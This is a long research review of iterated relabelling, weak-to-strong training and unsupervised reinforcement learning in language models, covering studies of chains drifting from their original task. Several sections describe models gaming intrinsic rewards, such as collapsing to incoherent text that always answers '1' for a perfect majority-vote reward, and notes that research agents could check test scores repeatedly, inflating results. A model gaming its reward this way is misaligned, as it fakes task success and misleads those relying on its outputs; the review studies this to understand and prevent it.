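Only items on which the two functions disagree count towards these totals, but a relabelled training set can easily contain hundreds or thousands of them. If 80 of 100 answers fit B and 20 fit A, they favour B by a factor of 4⁶⁰, or about 10³⁶, so B would be far more probable even with a prior of a million to one for A.

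So even if EleutherAI's conjecture is correct, its two rounds of relabelling could not have shown it. We can't infer from the lack of consistent change where a hundred rounds would lead.

Real models should drift faster than the table suggests. A model tends to make the same error on similar items, so a thousand labels provide less evidence than a thousand independent answers. But EleutherAI's students pass on their predicted probabilities without random noise. In the idealised theory, a chain with no noise and no overlap between hypotheses never moves. Any drift in the real loop would then have to come from imperfect learning, such as the loss of weak patterns in the regression models.

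*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that lengthening the training sessions slightly and steadily is enough to stop a chain of learners from losing what the first learner was taught. Plain strong-to-strong training uses the same number of examples in every round, so it lacks this protection.

### Chains of people and chains of language models

In the best-known experimental test, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007, *Iterated Learning*) taught people a relationship between two continuous quantities and then tested them on it. Each participant's test answers became the training examples for the next. According to Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*), the chains of participants converged within one to four generations on positive linear functions, in which the two quantities rise together in a straight line, regardless of the relationship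 the first participant had learned.

This is what the conjecture predicts, and it shows how completely a chain can lose its original task. But experiments with people typically pass on far fewer examples than a relabelled training set contains, and people remember those examples imperfectly, so a human chain would lose the task faster.

Guo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 50,000 passages of text, had each fine-tuned model write 50,000 new ones, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. They did this for ten generations. Starting from a fresh copy each time makes the experiment closer to strong-to-strong training than most work on models trained on their own output, although the models generated free text instead of labels.

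Guo and colleagues started one chain from ordinary text and another from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For Llama, the score in the chain that started from ordinary text rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the third generation and then fell to 0.31. In the other chain, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. They interpret the similar final scores as evidence that both chains were converging to the model's prior.

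That is possible, but the first chain was still falling by about 0.02 per generation at the end, so it had not converged. Two declining scores can pass through similar values without converging to the same one. The setting used to generate text also affects the result, alongside the model's prior. It makes likely words even more likely, which sharpens the model's existing preferences in every generation.

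In the two-hypothesis example, 50,000 independent observations would have kept the chain from changing. Here the text changed measurably within a few generations, and the models increasingly replaced rare irregular verb forms with regular ones, such as "wringed" for "wrung". So the Bayesian arithmetic exaggerates how well a large dataset protects the original information. But a smaller dataset did protect it less, as the arithmetic predicts. With a tenth of the passages, the consistency score peaked in the first or second generation instead of the third.

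Short experiments can also be misleading, since one that stopped after two generations would have shown the score improving but not the decline that followed.

### Unsupervised methods that find the wrong feature

If many rounds erase the original labels, the loop becomes an unsupervised method that uses only the model and the inputs. Other unsupervised methods therefore give some idea of what it might converge to.

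One of them is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It tries to find out what a model takes to be true without using any labels. The researchers answer each question with both "yes" and "no", record the model's internal activations for each version, and train a probe to turn these into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the answer is true. The probe minimises

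(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared difference rewards consistency, because "yes" and "no" can't both be true. The other term rewards confidence, because a probe that always gave 0.5 would also be perfectly consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, can satisfy this test. Take a probe that sets p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question mentions a river, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. Both terms are zero for every question, so the probe gets a perfect score even though it detects only whether the question mentions a river. In their experiments, unsupervised methods tended to find whichever feature was most prominent in the activations.

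Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One of these methods, like Liu and colleagues' loop, repeatedly relabels the data, using the model's own labels as examples in the prompt.

They first gave the models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and asked which was correct. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than five points, and changing the tense changed them by less than two.

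Another test used political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. The methods mostly labelled by political leaning when prompted for it. When prompted for accuracy, their labels still matched political leaning more than accuracy, except for some combinations of many probes. On a set of online comments, most methods labelled by toxicity even when prompted for sexually explicit content. The relabelling method was the exception, so iteration does not always lead to the rival feature.

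These results show that a salient feature can displace the intended one, but they don't show that repeated relabelling causes this. Canavan and colleagues don't report how the labels changed between iterations, so the relabelling method may have followed political leaning from the start. They also inferred which features were salient from the results themselves, and none of their methods fine-tuned the model.

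### When the salient function is the right one

Convergence to a salient function is useful if that function is the intended task. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, rely on this. Their method, internal coherence maximisation or ICM, searches for the set of labels that scores highest on

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

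Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the pretrained model gives each label when it sees the rest as examples, so it is high if the model can predict each label from all the others. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same problem that are both labelled correct. The weight α balances mutual predictability against contradictions.

ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It always keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, which helps it escape poor solutions.

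Llama models trained on ICM's labels were nearly as accurate as those trained on true labels, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% at checking mathematics solutions and 90.9% against 92.0% at recognising truthful answers. At judging which reply was more helpful and harmless, they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on ordinary human labels. Starting the search with all the labels wrong reduced accuracy only moderately.

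Wen and colleagues then designed a task to make ICM fail. They labeled whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, presumably because the pretrained model had learned a concept of poem quality that had nothing to do with the sun.

We can't infer from this failure how strong-to-strong training would perform on the same task, because ICM never had any labels from someone who liked the sun. A weak supervisor could supply them, and the first student could learn the rule. The conjecture is that later students would lose it.

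Wen and colleagues also built a larger-scale version of ICM that relabels and retrains. It splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, relabels the part it left out, and resolves contradictions in favor of the most confident prediction. After doing this for every part, it trains the model on all the new labels and repeats. Unlike strong-to-strong training, it continues from the updated weights.

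They used this version on 5,000 preference comparisons to train a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet. An assistant trained with that reward model did as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels, but worse on mathematics and coding. A loop without true labels can therefore end near the intended task, at least when a prompt describes the task, the model already understands it well, and a consistency check rules out some wrong answers.

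Simpler loops may work as well as ICM. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared several with it. According to Canavan and colleagues, that work found that repeated relabelling in the prompt produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for optimism by treating methods like these as a search for behaviour that is jointly likely under the pretrained model. The best prior is the one closest to the process that generated the data, and the paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available approximation. This is convincing where human writing mostly reflects the truth, but on a question that people often get wrong, a model that predicts human writing well may have a strong prior for the common mistake.

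Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with true labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, and the model did substantially better with ICM's. They suspect that ICM's errors fit the model's own understanding of the task. This is some evidence against the earlier suggestion that Zhou and colleagues' students got worse because they easily learned the errors of another copy of themselves. But Wen and colleagues gave the model the labels as examples in a prompt, and their random errors were unlike those of a weak supervisor.

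### Three possible endpoints

The loop might converge to the intended task, another salient function or a constant answer. Wen and colleagues saw the constant answer when they removed the consistency check. Giving every example the same label scores well on mutual predictability because each label is easy to predict from the others. The labels collapsed this way almost every time when the task was comparing replies, but rarely when it was judging whether answers were truthful.

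EleutherAI's training has some protection against the student giving nearly every example the same label. Its default loss turns the student's current predictions into yes-or-no answers by comparing them with the median of the last 32, so about half always count as "yes". Liu and colleagues balanced the classes in their prompts, which has a similar effect. Neither measure prevents a student from learning another function that also splits the data roughly in half.

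Some chains may also get stuck before reaching any of these endpoints, as Liu and colleagues' loop did when it started from reasoning unrelated to the question. In the theorem's terms, that start behaved like a hypothesis that the chain could enter but not leave. Where a chain ends up then still depends on where it started.

Some measurements can't separate the endpoints. Successive students will agree with each other at all three. Confidence is little help either: Canavan and colleagues found that unsupervised methods were about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics. These measurements are more useful, if the researcher has labels for both the intended task and a plausible rival that is unrelated to it:

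| | Intended task | Another salient function | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC on the intended task | High | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| ROC AUC on the rival's labels | About 0.5 | High, if it is the right rival | About 0.5 |
| Share of "yes" answers | Close to the true share | Close to the rival's share | Near 0% or 100% |

Giving the same answer to every example guarantees a ROC AUC of exactly 0.5 only if the scores are identical too. A student could answer "yes" to everything and still rank the examples correctly, which would mean that it can still do the task and only its threshold is wrong.

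A student that ends at the rival function might have started there, so a researcher testing the conjecture would have to start the loop from each function in turn. The political statements would suit this test because their two sets of labels are uncorrelated. One weak supervisor would learn to label accuracy and another to label political leaning, and each would start its own chains on the same statements. If both sets of chains ended at political leaning, the model's preferences would have determined the result despite the initial labels. If each set kept the function it started with, the initial labels would have determined it. If both ended at accuracy, the conjecture could still be right, but the researcher would have been wrong about which function is more salient.

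The researcher should measure salience before running the loop, for example by counting how many true labels a fresh copy needs to learn each function, so that the outcome doesn't decide which function counts as most salient. The experiment would also need many more than two rounds, and some chains with only a few dozen labels per round, to give any drift time to appear. Running several chains from each starting point would show whether they end at each function about as often as the prior predicts, as expected of learners that sample from their posterior, or almost always at the most salient one. No one appears to have published such an experiment with fine-tuned language models.

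## What happens when language models train on their own answers at length?

The direct tests of strong-to-strong training stopped after one or two rounds. Reinforcement learning runs much longer, with a language model learning from its own answers over hundreds or thousands of updates. Early on, the model often improves almost as much as it would with the correct answers. If training continues on a large set of problems, accuracy usually falls, sometimes to zero.

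### Learning from a majority vote

The most common version works like this:

1. Draw a small batch of problems and sample several solutions to each from the current model.
2. Treat the most common final answer to each problem as its label.
3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the weights so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

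The vote can be right more often than a single solution. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many different answers, the most common answer is the right one. Training can then teach the model to give that answer every time.

This loop has no weak supervisor, so the first labels come from the pretrained model itself. The weights carry over from one update to the next, whereas strong-to-strong training restarts from the pretrained weights each round. A problem's label also changes whenever the model's most common answer to it changes, but in strong-to-strong training the labels stay fixed during each round.

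### Early gains and a later decline

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues applied majority-vote training to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. Each update used 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. They trained separate copies on three sets of problems: 12,000 from the MATH collection, 919 from past AIME contests (an American school competition), and 17,398 from the harder DAPO collection. They tested the models on problems from other contests.

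Peak test accuracy was roughly double the starting accuracy with each training set. On the MATH and AIME problems, training on majority votes worked about as well as training on true answers. On DAPO, the two methods performed similarly at first, but accuracy with majority votes peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then declined. That peak was about 75% of the final accuracy reached with true answers.

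At 16 problems per update, that peak came between a third and just over halfway through the first pass over DAPO, so the model began to get worse before it had seen any problem twice. After 1,200 updates, it wrote incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem was. This gets a perfect reward because all 32 answers agree. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

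Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, used majority-vote training as a baseline for their own method. Their scores for Qwen3-8B-Base, in per cent, show how the choice of training problems matters:

| | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Majority votes, MATH problems | 79.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| True answers, MATH problems | 82.6 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
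| Majority votes, DAPO problems | 78.6 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| True answers, DAPO problems | 86.6 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

Harder training problems helped the model that learned from true answers but did little or nothing for the one that learned from majority votes, probably because the vote is more often wrong on hard problems. Majority-vote training collapsed in these experiments too, so its scores presumably come from before the collapse.

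### Five rewards and how they fail

The decline might be a matter of poor settings. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems. They compared five intrinsic rewards, meaning rewards that depend only on the model's own outputs. A token, in this table, is a word or a piece of one:

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
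|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | An answer that matches the most common one | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the solution as a whole | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log probability for the tokens in the solution | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty, on average, about the next token | Repetitive text |

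The answers get shorter because the reward is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003, so the model can raise its reward by writing less. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive but rewards repetition. Once a phrase has repeated a few times, the model gives the next tokens a probability close to 1, so every further repetition raises the average.

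Majority voting avoids both problems because it uses only the final answer. It and self-certainty failed more slowly. For much of early training, majority votes worked at least as well as true answers, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

He and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature, the number of problems per weight update, the penalty for moving away from the original model and the number of solutions per problem. Some settings delayed the decline considerably, but the model eventually declined under nearly all of them. When they combined all the settings that had helped, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

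He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, which goes a little further than their evidence. How long a model lasts depends heavily on its earlier training. Llama 3.1 8B failed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, but another 1.5B model, which had already learned from the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept assigning more than 80% of its rewards correctly throughout the run. They propose using the number of steps before collapse to measure how suitable a model is for reinforcement learning.

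### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues also prove a theorem about how majority-vote training can lead to sharpening, in which a model becomes more certain of the answers it already preferred.

Consider a single problem. The training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best new model has a known form. It multiplies the old probability of each solution y by a factor that depends on its reward r(y), then rescales everything to add up to 1:

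new(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that does the rescaling. Let p be the total probability of all solutions that end in the majority answer. Their reward is 1, so their combined weight becomes p × e^(1/β). All other solutions have a reward of 0, so their combined weight stays at 1 − p. Dividing one by the other removes Z:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Each update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, which is about 2.72 when β = 1. If the majority answer starts with a probability of 0.40, its odds are 0.67. One update raises the odds to 1.81, which is a probability of 0.64. The next three updates raise the probability to 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97.

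This formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong majority answer becomes more common as quickly as a right one. In the limit, the model always gives the answer that was most common at the start, although it can reach that answer by different routes.

The theorem explicitly assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout and that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the best new model. The second assumption is needed because real training takes only one step towards that model at a time. The formula also measures the KL divergence from the current model, not from the original one. If the original model stayed the reference point, the odds could never exceed e^(1/β) times their starting value, and with β = 1 the answer's probability in the example would stop rising at 0.64. In practice this makes little difference, because researchers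 use a very light penalty. Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001, which would put the limit at e^1000 times the starting odds, too high to have any practical effect.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 solutions per update. On each problem, the same answer remained the most common throughout, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 updates.

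### Why accuracy falls instead of levelling off

The theorem explains the early gains, but by itself it predicts a plateau rather than a collapse. Suppose the right answer is the most common one on six problems out of ten, with a probability of 0.40. On the other four, a wrong answer has a probability of 0.40 and the right one 0.20. The model's average accuracy starts at 32%. With β = 1, the first three updates raise it to 43%, 52% and 57%. Accuracy then levels off at 60%, the share of problems on which the most common answer was initially right.

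Accuracy can fall after that only if some majority answers change from right to wrong, which the theorem's first assumption rules out. Some did change in the long runs, where Zhang and colleagues found that the share of correct majority-vote labels rose briefly, then fell almost to zero.

The check on four separate problems could not have revealed this, because no other problem was there to interfere. When a model trains on thousands of problems, an update on one can change the answers to others because they all share the same weights. Always answering 1 earns full marks on every problem, and it may be easier to learn than difficult mathematics.

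In strong-to-strong training, the danger depends on whether the labels are soft or hard. A perfect copy trained on soft labels reproduces its predecessor's probabilities, so its predictions become no sharper, but one trained on hard labels assigns all the probability to its predecessor's preferred answer after a single round. In both cases the labels stay fixed during training, so answering 1 to everything doesn't help a copy match them unless its predecessor already did so.

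Shafayat and colleagues tested fixed labels by taking majority votes from the untrained model once and using them for the whole run. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated labels, and the model did about as well.

But fixed labels are not a complete safeguard. In a deliberately extreme experiment, He and colleagues stored both the labels and the sampled solutions for 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates without sampling any new solutions. The reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero on all three tests.

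### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, with 100 passes per problem. They used trajectory-level entropy as the reward instead of a majority vote. After each pass, they checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable next token.

On 22 of the 25 problems, training never changed whether the model's default answer was right or wrong, and only made the model more confident. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the two that improved, the sampled solution with the highest reward had usually been right even while the default answer was wrong, so training made the default answer match a preference the model already had.

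Training on wrong answers doesn't always do harm. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. They tested these copies on the two problems that had improved in the earlier experiment, which none of the copies had trained on. The answers to both went from wrong to right.

A likely explanation is that training teaches the model two things. It learns a particular wrong answer, which doesn't help on other problems. It also learns to favour its most probable solution more strongly, which helps on any problem where that solution is correct. The two test problems were known to be of this kind, so the experiment doesn't show how common such problems are.

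A larger test further supports the idea. He and colleagues selected 32 DAPO problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After the first 100 steps, every label in the training data was wrong. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 and AMC tests still rose.

Some of this improvement may come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. According to He and colleagues, *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the early gains from intrinsic rewards to the model learning the correct output format. The scores in *Co-rewarding* are consistent with this. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 72.4% of the MATH500 problems but only 27.8% of the much easier problems in GSM8K. Majority-vote training on MATH raised the GSM8K score to 89.8%. The model could surely do most of the arithmetic beforehand, so it probably had to learn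 how to present its answers, which a wrong label can teach as well as a right one.

So a rise in accuracy after relabelling wouldn't prove that the new labels were better in strong-to-strong training either. A fairer comparison would include a model that has learned the format but was trained on deliberately poor labels.

### Why small training sets are safer

The 32 wrong problems did not cause a collapse, and He and colleagues found that small training sets are generally stable. They trained models on 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. The models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, and the others collapsed. When the researchers repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

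A larger dataset is the greater danger here, which is the opposite of ordinary overfitting. The main reason is probably that training on a small set eventually stops changing the model. Each update compares a solution's reward with the average reward for the same problem. When all the solutions agree, every reward equals the average, and the problem no longer affects the weights. In 600 steps, the model sees each problem 600 times if there are 32 of them, 150 times if there are 128, about 38 times if there are 512, and only about once if there are 16,384. Its solutions can therefore reach full agreement on a small set, while a large set still has problems on which the model can raise its reward.

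He et al. offer a related explanation, that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice as high. But this doesn't explain why doubling such a small divergence should lead to collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without using the true answers, and tested it on the same problems. The model came to give one consistent answer to nearly every problem. Its accuracy stayed high, but was only modestly better than that of a majority vote among the untrained model's answers. The theorem predicts this, because sharpening makes a single solution as good as the original vote without changing the vote's result.

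Training on easier problems also helps. The same team trained a model on the third of DAPO's problems where the majority answer had the largest share of the votes, which can be selected without knowing the true answers. The model didn't collapse during three passes over these problems, and it reached accuracy comparable to that of a model trained with true answers on all of DAPO. Training was just as stable on a third chosen with the help of true answers. In that run, the reward quickly rose to about 0.9, so the model had little left to gain by cheating. The researchers say a longer run could still collapse.

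### Slowing down the teacher

The method in *Co-rewarding* keeps the majority vote but tries to stop the model from controlling its own labels. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions:

- In the first, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each question. The model answers both wordings, and the majority answer to one wording becomes the label for the other.
- In the second, the votes come from a separate teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.
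- The third version combines the two.

The published training curves on DAPO cover about 300 steps of 128 questions, or 2.7 passes over the 14,100 questions in the English part of the collection. Ordinary majority voting collapsed within that time, and so did the version with rephrased questions, which had been stable on MATH. Once a model answers 1 to everything, its answers to the original and rephrased questions always agree, so comparing them offers no protection. The version with a slow teacher remained stable.

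For Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO, the scores were:

| Source of the labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the current model | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Rephrased questions | 78.4 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Teacher that never changes | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Slow teacher and rephrased questions | 81.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 17.7 |
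| True answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

The comparison between the two teachers matters most for strong-to-strong training. The fixed teacher uses the original model's labels throughout, much like a single round of relabelling. The slowly updated teacher did better on all four tests, and its labels became steadily more accurate during training. Repeated relabelling can therefore produce better labels than the original model's majority vote, though the gains here were only 0.5 to 5.6 percentage points.

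It is less clear that the slow teacher would stay stable indefinitely. At the start of training, each step replaces about 1% of the teacher's weights with the student's. The researchers gradually reduce this share to 0.01%, so by the end the student barely changes the teacher. If this schedule covers 300 steps, the original model still makes up a little over a fifth of the teacher at the end, so the labels remain tied to the starting point throughout the run. If the same schedule were stretched over 3,000 steps, practically nothing of the original model would be left in the teacher.

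### Using the generated answer as a hint

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) changes both the problems and the way the model learns from its answers. The method starts with only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". In each round, the model writes new problems on these topics, each with an explanation and an answer. It must then reach the same answer without seeing the first one, for both the original wording and a paraphrase. The method drops problems that fail this check and those that the student already answers consistently.

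For each remaining problem, the student writes a solution after seeing only the question. A teacher, again a moving average of the student, reads the same solution but also has the generated explanation and answer in its prompt. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The generated answer is a hint for the teacher, and the student never has to reproduce it. The weights carry over between rounds, as in the reinforcement learning runs.

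This makes wrong answers far less harmful. Sick and colleagues turned off the filters and replaced 75% of the generated answers with wrong ones. They tested Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Its score fell from 42.7% to 40.8%, still above the 37.5% it had before training. The score of a copy that learned to imitate the answers directly fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

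With the filters on, training raised the MMLU score from 37.5% to 47.7% when the model had to answer without reasoning first. When the model was allowed to reason, training raised the score only from 69.9% to 71.1%. Most of the ten-point gain may therefore come from the model learning to answer directly some questions it could already answer by reasoning. With reasoning, the gain on GSM8K was larger, from 72.7% to 80.9%.

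On average across four tests with reasoning, the method scored slightly higher than a version that used human-written problems and solutions (63.0% versus 62.8% for the smaller model, and 76.0% versus 75.3% for the larger one). But training hurt performance outside the chosen topics. After training on three domains together, the smaller model's score on MATH-500 fell from 56.5% to 51.6%.

Sick and colleagues describe a procedure that can run for any number of rounds. They report that successive rounds bring improvement, but their main results compare finished models and don't track accuracy from round to round. Their problems for future work include how to tell, without labels, when to stop, which suggests they don't expect the gains to continue forever.

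### Is the collapse avoided or only delayed?

Collapse and the limits of the model's knowledge are separate problems, and the evidence on them differs. A model that learns from its own answers doesn't seem bound to collapse. Small training sets, easy problems, fixed labels and a slow teacher have each prevented collapse for the length of an experiment. Each either makes it harder for the model to raise its reward by changing its own labels or leaves it little reward to gain. But except with the smallest training sets, these runs lasted only a few passes over the data, so they can't rule out a later collapse. The most stable setting He and colleagues found with ordinary intrinsic rewards also looked sound for a few passes before it failed.

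We have much less reason to think these methods can take a model beyond what it already knows. A slow teacher can improve on the original votes, because learning from one problem sometimes helps with another. But on AIME 2024, the best version in *Co-rewarding* scored 17.7%, compared with 24.6% for training on true answers. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only amplify existing knowledge, and that errors the model makes consistently still pass their checks.

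A longer run would help settle whether the slow teacher prevents collapse or only delays it. The run would need several thousand steps on DAPO, with the teacher following the student at a constant rate instead of gradually stopping. If accuracy held up after the original model's share of the teacher had shrunk to almost nothing, the slow teacher would have done more than delay the decline.

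## What keeps the gains from vanishing?

In plain strong-to-strong training, the weak supervisor's labels are used only once, when the first student trains on them. Most attempts to keep or extend the gains anchor every round to outside information, such as the original labels, a supervisor's comparisons or new inputs. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a gain may come from the outside information or from the relabelling.

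### Keeping the weak labels in the loss

The cheapest anchor is the set of labels the researcher already has. Burns and colleagues' log-confidence loss, which EleutherAI used by default, combines each weak label with the student's own current answer:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here w(x) is the weak label, f(x) is the student's predicted probability, f̂(x) is that prediction turned into 0 or 1 by a threshold, and CE is cross-entropy. EleutherAI set α to 0.5. The formula is equivalent to training on the single target

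(1 − α) × w(x) + α × f̂(x)

so it relabels the data at every training step but leaves half of the weight on the original label.

Suppose the weak label is 0.2, the threshold is 0.5 and the student predicts 0.6. The student's answer becomes 1, and the target is 0.6. If the student had predicted 0.4, the target would have been 0.1. With these settings, the target is always on the side that the student already favours. A label that disagrees with the student can make it less sure of its answer but can't directly reverse that answer, whether it's right or wrong. Answers still change during training, because learning from one item affects the predictions for others.

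The modified loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of EleutherAI's 21 datasets, but the difference was not significant in a t-test. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, came closer to significance (p = 0.079), but the evidence for a typical gain is still weak. Burns and colleagues had found a much larger benefit for large models on language tasks, but not for small models or on chess. Results were no more convincing for two variants, one that used the student's probabilities without rounding them and one that trained only on items the student was unsure about.

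Both losses used the same weak labels, so any gain came from the student's own answers. But the loss anchors the student only while it includes the weak labels. In its relabelling rounds, EleutherAI replaced those labels with the previous student's predictions, and it reports no version that kept both.

### Treating the weak labels as evidence

A more elaborate way to reuse the weak labels is to estimate how far to trust each one. AI agents came up with this idea in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which set nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong training. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. In their experiments, the weak supervisor was a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters, the student was a Qwen3 model with four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies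 people preferred.

Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods on this task, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23. Several of the agents' methods scored far higher, but the agents could check their test scores as often as they liked, which biases those scores upward.

One of these methods, with a PGR of 0.78, works as follows:

1. Ask the untuned strong model which reply is better, using several prompt wordings and both orders of the replies. Its average preference gives a prior probability for each answer.
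2. For each item, record how confident the supervisor was, how strong and how stable the strong model's preference was, and whether the two agreed.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the supervisor would choose reply A if A were better, and how often it would choose A if B were better. The estimate uses no true labels. It comes from finding the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
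4. Combine the weak label with the prior by Bayes' rule. The result is a new soft label.
5. Train the student on the new labels, re-estimate the error rates with the student's predictions, and recompute the labels. Do this twice.

This is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden quantities, here the true labels, and refitting a model to them.

To see what step 4 does, suppose the strong model gives reply A a probability of 0.7 but the supervisor chose B:

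| Supervisor chooses A when A is better | Supervisor chooses A when B is better | New probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.21 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 |

A reliable supervisor's labels override the strong model's, and labels from a supervisor that guesses have no influence. The original weak labels are used in the calculation every time, so the student can't drift away from them unnoticed. Step 3 is the weak point because, if the supervisor and the strong model share a mistake, their agreement makes the supervisor look reliable.

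The four human-tuned methods included training on the weak labels alone and using the strong model's own knowledge without them. Neither scored above 0.23, which suggests that combining the two sources mattered. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues publish no ablation (a test that removes one component at a time), so we can't tell how much the repeated relabelling improved on the first set of combined labels. They also remark that modelling the probability that a label is correct may sound elegant but do worse in practice than simple self-distillation.

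The method didn't transfer well to helpfulness comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, where the best version gained half a point, which was within the noise. The untuned model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, since they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B, without any reasoning beforehand.

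### Labels from a model that hasn't seen the item

Another of the agents' methods is much closer to plain strong-to-strong training. It splits the data in half, trains a separate copy of the strong model on each half's weak labels, and has each copy label the half it did not train on. Statisticians call these out-of-fold predictions.

Out-of-fold labels add no information, but they avoid memorisation from the start. In the earlier half-remembering example, undoing memorisation took two extra rounds. However, each labelling model trains on half as much data.

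The full method, which the agents called Epiplexity, then trains another copy on the out-of-fold labels and records how much its loss on each item falls during training. A small fall suggests that the label is noise, so the method moves the labels of the 40% of items whose loss fell least towards 0.5 before training the final student. The full method reached a PGR of 0.62, but no ablation separates the effect of the out-of-fold labels from that of the other steps.

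A comparison with the agents' other published methods still helps:

| Method | What the final student trains on | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS and evolution strategy | Weak labels, weighted by agreement with an unsupervised probe, then a search for consistent answers | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Weak labels combined with the strong model's predictions | 0.78 |
| Overlap Density | The half of the weak labels that best fit the strong model's representations | 0.75 |
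| MDL curriculum | The half of the weak labels with the highest confidence, then all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Out-of-fold labels, softened where they look like noise | 0.62 |
| Best human-tuned method | Not specified | 0.23 |

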